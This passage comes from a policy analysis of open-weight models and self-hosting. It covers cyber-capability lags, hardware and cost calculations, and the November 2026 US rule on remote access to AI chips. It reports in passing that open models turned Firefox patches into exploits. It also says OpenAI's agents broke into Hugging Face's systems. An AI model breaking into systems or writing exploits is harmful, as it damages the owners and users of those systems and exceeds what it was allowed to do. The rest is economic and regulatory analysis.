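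Estimates for cyberattacks vary more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering or exploiting a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. Both lags were shorter than the six to 10 months that AISI had measured through most of 2025.

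AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later tests suggest that open models have not caught up quickly. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". According to The Decoder, the two institutes then tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

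In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model for cyber work, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In a September test of visual reasoning, which used photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. These tests differ too much from the earlier ones to show that the lag grew, but they suggest that a user forced to switch to open models in late 2026 would lose about half a year of progress in these fields.

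### Why equal benchmark scores can mislead

Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. An open model that matches a hosted one on a public benchmark may therefore do worse on a customer's own work.

Long tasks can also magnify a small difference in accuracy. Suppose that a hosted model gets 99.7 percent of steps right and an open one 99 percent, and that one wrong step ruins the job. On a five-step task, the hosted model succeeds 98.5 percent of the time and the open one 95 percent, a gap many users wouldn't notice. On a 200-step task, the rates are 55 and 13 percent. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the difference also depends on how well each model detects errors.

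AISI's results fit this pattern, since GLM-5.2 fell further behind in the simulated network than on the short tasks. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

The evidence on coding is more favourable to open models. The newsletter item *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), came second only to Claude Opus 4.8 on three benchmarks of coding tasks that last several hours. The newsletter cites the model-sharing site Hugging Face as its source, so the scores may be Z.ai's own. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and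 agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work.

Even the best hosted models can't yet do some long tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees. A user who is cut off from hosted models therefore loses most on tasks that those models can do but open models can't.

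Much office work is easier than that. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* lists routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service as jobs that businesses can give to cheaper models. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. However, the other 5 percent could include the most valuable ones.

Open models can also do some dangerous work. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. An attacker who only wants to do this doesn't need a frontier model. Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend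 itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all the weights in fast memory. The space they take up is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 1,488 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 744 at 8 bits and 372 at 4 bits. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters takes at least 19 chips at 16 bits, ten at 8 bits or five at 4 bits. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens at a time, so a server that handles long documents needs well over the minimum.

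Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the stored values become much coarser. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves both the memory needed and the data the chip has to read for each token. The rounding can make answers worse, and a loss too small to notice in one answer may still matter over hundreds of steps.

The table applies the formula to four sizes of machine.

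| Hardware | Memory | Most parameters at 4 bits | Can it hold GLM-5.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics card | 32 GB | 64 billion | No |
| Desktop computer built for AI | 128 GB | 256 billion | No |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 1,280 billion | At 4 bits |
| Two such servers | 1,280 GB | 2,560 billion | At 8 bits |

The parameter limits leave no room for working memory. For Nvidia's RTX 5090, a 32-gigabyte gaming card, Epoch AI uses a practical limit of about 40 billion parameters instead of 64 billion.

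### Mixture-of-experts and distillation

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts.

Using only some of its parameters for each token also makes a model faster on small machines, where speed depends mostly on how quickly the chip can read the weights. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon and Narayan, 2026) gives a reading speed of around 500 gigabytes a second for Apple's chips and 4,800 to 8,000 for data-centre chips. A conventional model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and the chip must read all of it for every token. An Apple chip could therefore produce at most about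 31 tokens a second for one user. If only 3 billion parameters are active, the chip reads 1.5 gigabytes per token, and the maximum rises to about 330 tokens a second.

Saad-Falcon and Narayan nevertheless think that mixture-of-experts models suit data centres better. A busy data centre has enough requests to keep all the experts in use, while on one person's computer most of them sit idle. They want developers to build small conventional models for local use. That makes sense for a 32-gigabyte card, where idle experts waste scarce memory. On a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of slower memory, the speed advantage of mixture-of-experts models may well matter more.

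Distilling a large model into a smaller one saves both memory and computation. In Epoch's data, for example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A version with the same number of parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on output from its much larger R1, scored 62 percent. The small model may not have gained all of R1's abilities, since it may have learned mainly the kinds of problem in its training examples.

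Developers can combine these methods. A distilled mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters takes up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a gaming graphics card with room left for working memory.

### Larger open models and better small ones

The best open models are becoming too large for small servers. At 8 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model of 2024, needs 405 gigabytes of memory and fits on one server with eight H100s. GLM-5.2 needs 744 gigabytes at the same precision, which is more than that server has. A company that wants to run the best open model therefore has to buy more hardware than it would have two years ago, or store the weights at lower precision.

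Models that fit on a consumer graphics card have improved quickly. In Epoch's data, Mistral 7B scored 18 percent on GPQA Diamond in October 2023, Gemma 2 27B scored 36 percent in June 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent in July 2025. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

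Epoch's newer data are consistent with this. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scored 144.9 on the capabilities index, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading model of March 2025. The lag is therefore about 11 months, with wide uncertainty. The score is for Alibaba's hosted version, so it applies to a model run on a home computer only if the downloadable version is as good and quantization doesn't degrade it much.

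Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 needs nearly 12 times the card's memory at 4 bits, so the forecast depends on small models becoming much better. It is still more cautious than Epoch's estimate that gaming cards lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the frontier of early 2026, so that lag would bring its level of capability to a gaming card by early 2027.

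*Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), a study from Stanford's Hazy Research, tested how much everyday use small models can already handle. The researchers sent more than a million queries, including real chatbot conversations, to over 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters. For 88.7 percent of the single-turn queries, at least one model could answer correctly. To get that result in practice, a user would have to know which model to choose for each question. The best single model answered 71.3 percent correctly, up from 23.2 percent in 2023.

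These figures cover single questions, which favour small models. Snorkel AI, a company involved in the study, says that local models trail frontier models by up to 45 percentage points when they have to use tools, plan far ahead or process long documents. Saad-Falcon and Narayan agree that cloud models are still better at browsing and coding tasks, while small models have little room left to improve on chat and simple retrieval.

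They expect people to use both local and cloud models. They estimate that sending easy queries to a local model and hard ones to the cloud cuts energy, computing and cost by 60 to 80 percent compared with sending everything to the cloud. A provider could therefore keep a customer but no longer see most of their requests, so the number of businesses that pay for a hosted model may understate the move to private machines.

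Some of these combined systems would stop working if the user lost the hosted model. In the Stanford group's Minions project, a hosted model divides a long task into small pieces, a local model works on them, and the hosted model assembles the answer. This kept 97.9 percent of GPT-4o's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost. OpenJarvis, a later project, uses a hosted model to tune the local system in advance and then runs entirely on the user's machine. It would keep working if the user lost the hosted model, though the user would need another strong model to continue tuning it.

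### What it costs to own a server

AISI's tests give a rough idea of hosted prices in mid-2026. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens in its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 ($0.46 per million tokens) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Other kinds of work may cost more per token, because agents reread the same text many times and providers often discount repeated text.

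Suppose that a company wants to run GLM-5.2 at 4 bits on a server with eight H100s. At 2025 prices the chips cost about $250,000. The other figures here are assumptions: $50,000 for the rest of the server, a working life of four years, $10,000 a year for electricity and $40,000 a year for part of an engineer's time. The server then costs $125,000 a year, and it becomes cheaper than the hosted model above

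$125,000 ÷ $0.46 per million tokens ≈ 272 billion tokens a year.

| Tokens a year | Own server | Hosted GLM-5.2 | Hosted Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $125,000 | $4,600 | $8,500 |
| 100 billion | $125,000 | $46,000 | $85,000 |
| 272 billion | $125,000 | $125,000 | $231,000 |
| 500 billion | $125,000 | $230,000 | $425,000 |

At 10 billion tokens a year, the server costs 27 times as much as the hosted version of GLM-5.2. At 500 billion, the server is cheaper if it can handle the load. That load would average nearly 16,000 tokens a second around the clock, or about four times as many if all the work arrived during office hours.

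Compared with Opus 4.6, the server breaks even at only 147 billion tokens. But a company can also save money by switching from Opus to hosted GLM-5.2. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks, but that saving comes from changing models and doesn't require a private server. If hosted DeepSeek V4-Pro were good enough, the company would need to process over 10 trillion tokens a year before its GLM-5.2 server paid off.

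Hosted prices also fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If the company needs 500 billion tokens a year at today's quality, and the hosted price drops fivefold each year, the hosted model costs about $287,000 over four years and the server costs $500,000. The server's owner can still download better models and get more work out of the same machine, but misses the savings from newer chips and competition between sellers.

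A shortage of memory chips in 2026 has raised hardware prices. If the shortage added 30 percent to the price of the server in this example, the break-even would rise from 272 billion to about 321 billion tokens a year. Serving platforms also pay more for new hardware, but they can spread the increase over far more use.

A shortage could also favour companies that already own their chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a rough estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. In November Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, still much less than the estimated growth in demand. If this continues, providers may have to raise prices or ration access.

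People may already own hardware that can run small models. The forum member who processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 in electricity saved $380 compared with the cheapest API. At that rate, someone who bought a $2,500 card for such work would have to process about 53 billion tokens to recover the price, but a person who already owned the card for playing games would save money from the start.

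### Why serving platforms are usually cheaper

Serving platforms can share the cost of each chip among many customers, because once a chip has read the weights from memory, it can apply them to many people's requests at once. For example, a data-centre chip that reads 4,800 gigabytes a second can read a 16-gigabyte model 300 times a second, so it produces at most 300 tokens a second for one user. With 50 users it could produce up to 15,000 a second in total, as long as it has enough computing power and working memory.

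Platforms can also keep their machines busier. A company that uses its server for 40 hours a week leaves it idle three-quarters of the time. A platform has customers in different time zones, and some of them will accept a delay for a lower price. If its machines are busy 72 percent of the time, the same hardware costs a third as much per token.

Data-centre chips are also more efficient. Hazy Research found that one 32-billion-parameter model delivered 1.5 times as much accuracy per watt on Nvidia's B200 as on Apple's M4 Max. Saad-Falcon and Narayan put the disadvantage at 1.4 to 7.4 times across the local chips in the study.

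Most customers who leave a hosted model to save money will therefore do better on a serving platform than on their own server, and someone could still monitor them there. The critics' prediction about private servers depends more on people who self-host for other reasons.

### Who self-hosts anyway

DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that in-house models cost less, protect businesses from being cut off, keep their data private and make AI spending easier to control. The calculation above supports the cost claim for heavy, steady use and for people who already own the hardware, but not for most small users.

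Some organisations will pay extra for privacy or control. At 100 billion tokens a year, the server in the example costs $79,000 more than hosted GLM-5.2. A bank or hospital might pay that to keep customer or patient records on its own machines. A business with lighter use could choose a smaller model, if it is good enough for the work.

A company that mainly fears a cut-off can prepare for one much more cheaply than by buying a server. It can download GLM-5.2, which at 8 bits fits on an ordinary one-terabyte drive, test it on rented machines, and rent them again only if it loses its hosted model. Storing the copy costs so little that it is worth keeping even if a cut-off seems unlikely.

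This cheap fallback makes it easier for a company to leave a hosted model, as the critics expect, but it works only while the company can rent computing power.

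## Whether training can move away from large clouds

A few rented machines are enough to run a downloaded model, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months. A developer that loses access to that much rented computing power has few other places to get it. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences to supply advanced AI chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a modest amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Many of these companies had started renting abroad after earlier US controls stopped them from buying the chips.

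### How chip controls pushed Chinese developers to rent

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies, and a year later it widened the ban. But the rules did not address renting, as Allison and Triolo (2024) point out in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*. A Chinese company could still pay a data centre in another country to run its training on the same chips.

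National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the chips then plummeted in China and rose in neighbouring countries, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers. Smugglers probably took some of those chips into China, but renting chips appeared to be legal and was easier than smuggling them.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples of Chinese companies seeking computing power abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips.

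This displacement was the opposite of the one critics of controls fear. Companies that would have run chips in their own buildings instead rented them from cloud providers that could, in principle, see how they used them. The gain in oversight was probably small, though. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' work, and thinks Chinese companies preferred foreign data centres to American ones because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

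The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips rented overseas could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The estimate doesn't measure how much computing the controls pushed overseas. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and how much computing power they would have rented abroad anyway to serve foreign customers.

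### The 2024 proposal to check cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, including customers who came through resellers. When a foreign customer trained a large AI model, the cloud company would have had to report the dates, the expected computing power and the customer's security practices. The government could also have made cloud companies close the accounts of malicious hackers.

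Three American companies had about two-thirds of the world market for this kind of cloud service, so the checks would have covered much of it. Allison and Triolo questioned how cloud companies would get all the information, since they would probably have to ask customers how they had tested their models. Foreign governments might also object. A group of French experts warned President Macron that the plan could "reinforce American dominance".

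The department meant to issue final rules by the end of 2024, but it doesn't appear to have issued any, and in May 2026 Tan still called the cloud "a largely unregulated channel". President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025. But the identity checks also rested on an order he had signed in January 2021, so the revocation doesn't fully explain why the department seems never to have finalized them. An earlier attempt to write them had stalled when the industry objected.

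The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill, which has not become law, would treat remote use of a chip as an export, even when the chip is in the United States. In the same month, the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) described this as sending "mixed signals". A Chinese developer planning several years ahead could not tell whether buying chips or renting them would be easier.

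### What the November 2026 rule restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the new rule in mid-November. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or one of the roughly two dozen countries under US arms embargoes. A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100s exceed the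 threshold, as do 334 of the newer B200s.

The rule applies only to a certain class of customers. A German carmaker could rent 50,000 H100s in Norway for its own use without triggering it, but a Shanghai start-up renting 800 in the same building would trigger it.

The controls may also apply to intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS also counts computing power that a customer from elsewhere rents to train models for a covered company or provide models to one. Read literally, this could include a European start-up that rents 800 H100s and sells a Chinese company access to its model, so a compute control may also restrict access to hosted models.

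The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule as counting all covered companies' access together. On that reading, ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would put a site over the limit.

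A chip supplier must find out how a data centre screens the companies that rent from it, including their indirect owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Foreign data centres need a steady supply of new chips, so this gives BIS leverage over them that the 2024 proposal lacked.

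The rule also covers chips that are already in place. If a data centre starts renting enough of them to a covered company, it needs a licence even if someone else imported them. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue after that, they "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. They don't need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must report these shipments monthly. A Malaysian university with no Chinese customers may therefore need a licence for chips that a French one could receive without one. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception, though other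 law firms' summaries do not.

The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only to recommend products or content, provided the supplier reports it. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's introduction says such services may continue for only 90 days without a licence. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could clear up the contradiction.

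### Gaps and legal doubts

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, according to National Law Review. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. That might increase oversight, since US intelligence agencies can legally collect information on foreigners from American cloud companies. Companies that went abroad to avoid this oversight may prefer to do without the chips.

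Lawyers also question whether BIS has the power to issue every part of the rule. WilmerHale recalls that BIS once advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

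BIS also asserts that some rentals were already illegal. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now says this rule always covered a data centre if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power, and asks companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

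If BIS can reinterpret the rules for past rentals, companies from countries the rule doesn't cover may also see a reason to own some hardware or use non-American chips.

### What a cluster at the threshold can train

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training rarely comes close to a chip's peak speed, so assume that it achieves 40 percent. If 750 H100s, just under the limit, run all year, they deliver

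750 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The table compares this with three legal or proposed thresholds.

| Size of training run | Where the figure comes from | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | Upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | About 6 weeks |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | About 13 months |
| 10²⁶ operations | President Biden's 2023 executive order | Almost 11 years |

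A company under the limit can still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At that rate, 750 chips would need about five months to train the same model.

Lower precision speeds up training. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16, but its TPP stays the same because each operation counts for half as much. A developer that could do all its training at 8 bits and still reach 40 percent of peak speed would finish the 10²⁶ run in a little over five years. Newer chips don't help in the same way, because a faster chip also has a higher TPP, so a company can rent fewer of them.

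WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", and many existing rentals are far above it. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips were B200s, they totaled about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. Tencent's 15,000 chips totaled 45 times the limit. Tan says INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems to understate their capacity, since they could have delivered about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year and repeated the training run for DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks. A company that stayed within the limit would take much longer to do the same work.

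### How quickly the threshold loses its effect

As training methods improve, the same 750 chips can produce better models. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, the time until one year's work on the cluster is enough to match today's 10²⁶ run is

t = ln(10.7) ÷ ln(g),

where 10.7 is the number of years that the run would take now.

Researchers disagree widely about g. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That makes g roughly 3. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated g at about 6. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team published an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 that put g between 16 and 60.

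| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Source of the estimate | Years until one year's work is enough | Years until the model is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 times | Epoch AI | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 16 times | Technical Governance Team, low end | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The calculation assumes a constant rate, a cluster that never grows, and a developer that learns of every improvement immediately. The last assumption is doubtful, since leading companies keep some of their methods secret.

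The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text after their main training. The Technical Governance Team measured how little compute a later model needed to reach a capability that an earlier one already had, and included gains from later stages of training. A developer that is catching up can learn from a stronger model's answers, but the first company to reach a capability can't. The higher rates may therefore depend on continued access to stronger models, and controls on hosted models could lower those rates.

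The rate also seems to depend on how capable the model is. Mertens and colleagues' analysis implies that shared improvements reduce the computing power needed at the frontier by a factor of around 2.3 a year. For a modest fixed score, the computing power needed fell about fivefold a year, if that fall covered the same two and a half years. A 10²⁶ run is near the top of the capability range, so the slower rates may be the better guide at first. At a factor of 2.3 a year, one year's work would be enough after 2.8 years.

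Larger developers use the same improvements, so the cluster still trails the frontier. For a capability that is dangerous in itself, the rule delays a developer that stays within the limit by perhaps two or three years, or less if the higher estimates of the rate of improvement are right.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concluded that caps on computing power were unlikely by themselves to slow improvements in training methods dramatically. The study catalogued 36 advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power each had taken to develop. Half would still have been possible under a cap of either eight H100s or the total computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

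The new rule allows covered companies almost 95 times as many chips as that eight-chip cap, so this evidence suggests that most such research would still be possible. But the study's list includes only successful advances, and testing ideas that fail also takes computing power. The computing power required for the most demanding advances was also doubling every year, according to the study.

### Buying chips instead of renting them

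Outside the restricted countries and the five added destinations, a company can buy its own cluster. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 750 H100s would cost around $23 million, and the 48,000 needed to finish a 10²⁶ run in 60 days would cost $1.5 billion. Neither figure includes the buildings or most of the other equipment.

The smaller cluster would draw roughly one megawatt. In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so a cluster of this size could easily go unnoticed. But its owner has little reason to hide it or to leave the cloud, because the November rule doesn't limit how much computing such a company may rent.

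Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia also told CNA that it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, although the Trump administration had approved some sales.

Chinese-made chips are the obvious alternative. Beijing has been pressing its technology companies to use them, and Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is the most powerful AI chip in China. But James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, told CNA that Chinese AI companies still depended heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

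If foreign rentals would have supplied a third of China's computing power, as the Institute for Progress estimates, and all of them disappeared, the other sources combined would have to grow by half to make up for the loss. The actual loss should be smaller, since BIS may grant licences and the rule allows small rentals. China will probably have less computing power in the short run. Over several years, demand could shift from foreign rentals to Chinese chipmakers, and training would then take place in Chinese data centres where American suppliers have no influence.

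Smuggling is another source of chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That is nearly 600 times the number of H100s that would put a data centre over the rule's limit. If the average smuggled chip is about as fast as an H100, it is also more than nine times the number needed for a 60-day run of 10²⁶ operations. But the chips presumably belong to many separate owners, so the total doesn't show that any one developer could gather enough for such a run.

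### First reactions to the rule

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could interfere with its plans for data centres abroad. These statements are early evidence that the rule restricts training, because Tencent had an obvious reason to reassure its investors and did not, but they don't show where the training will go.

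Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia had already told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's condition resembles BIS's test of whether a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre, but meeting it doesn't guarantee compliance with the new limit. A site that rented 45 percent of its 2,000 H100s to Chinese customers would meet Nvidia's condition, but those 900 chips would still exceed 12 million TPP.

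On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Tan describes a precedent from 2025, when China responded to wider US export controls and tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and other components. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. A similar bargain could end the new rule before its effects on training become clear.

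The rule may also lead foreign data centres to switch chips instead of losing customers. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could lead owners to replace American chips with Chinese ones. A Malaysian data centre could then keep its Chinese customers without an American licence. For now, a shortage of Chinese chips for export limits such switching. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

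### Training across many sites

Developers could also move training off the large clouds by combining many small clusters over the internet, but communication between the clusters would be slow. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, this means exchanging about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which takes 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit link in a data centre and 160 seconds over a one-gigabit internet connection.

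*DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reduced this burden by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. With eight groups of chips, this matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. Spread over 500 steps, the 160-second exchange adds about a third of a second to each step.

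Several groups have since trained models this way. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s in several countries. In March 2026 another project described Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, as the largest model yet trained by participants spread around the world. A common approximation for training operations is six times the parameters times the training tokens. By that estimate, INTELLECT-1 took roughly 6 × 10²² operations for about a trillion tokens, and Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ for 1.1 trillion.

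Training Covenant-72B took eight times as many operations as a similar run 16 months earlier, but still only about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. A single cluster at the new rule's threshold could do the same training in under three weeks. If such projects kept growing at that pace, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in 2029, though two runs are too few for a reliable forecast.

Larger models will also be harder to train this way. For a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange is 2,000 gigabytes and takes more than four hours over the one-gigabit connection, unless the developers compress it. Each site normally needs enough memory to train a full copy of the model, which rules out most small owners. Participants also drop out, and training can become less effective when more sites take part and combine their results less often.

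Even with no such losses, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run lasting one year would take about 8,000 H100s. These could be spread across 500 sites with 16 each, just within the size that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. An open project might recruit that many sites, but a secret one would struggle to. Dean Ball argues that decentralised training will defeat compute thresholds. He may prove right for thresholds around 10²⁴ FLOP, but the runs so far give his argument little support at 10²⁶.

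Big developers can already split training across data centres because they own or rent fast private links. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several. This reduces the electricity needed at each site, but the sites remain large and easy to find. Under the November rule, digitally linked sites that pool their work count as one, so a covered company can't stay within the limit just by dividing a run among them.

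### Adapting a model that already exists

Fine-tuning can move much more easily. Suppose a company wants to retrain all of Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens of its own documents. The approximation gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

The work needs about four times as much memory as the model, so it would take 48 H100s, or six standard servers. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would finish in under four hours. The same company could rent more than 15 times as many chips without reaching the November threshold.

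Adaptation that needs more computing power is also feasible outside large clouds. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 hours of chip time, worth $294,000 at rental prices, to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1. That was about 5 percent of the chip time used to train V3, and 750 chips could do it in about eight days. Some newer models need far more computing power at this stage, so the most capable ones may cost more to reproduce.

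A Chinese start-up that loses a large rental contract can still download an open-weight model and adapt it on rented chips below the limit, or on a few servers of its own. It can't easily train a model that matches the frontier, so it depends on Alibaba, DeepSeek or another large developer to keep finding enough chips to train new models and publishing their weights.

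## Which users move, and what oversight is lost

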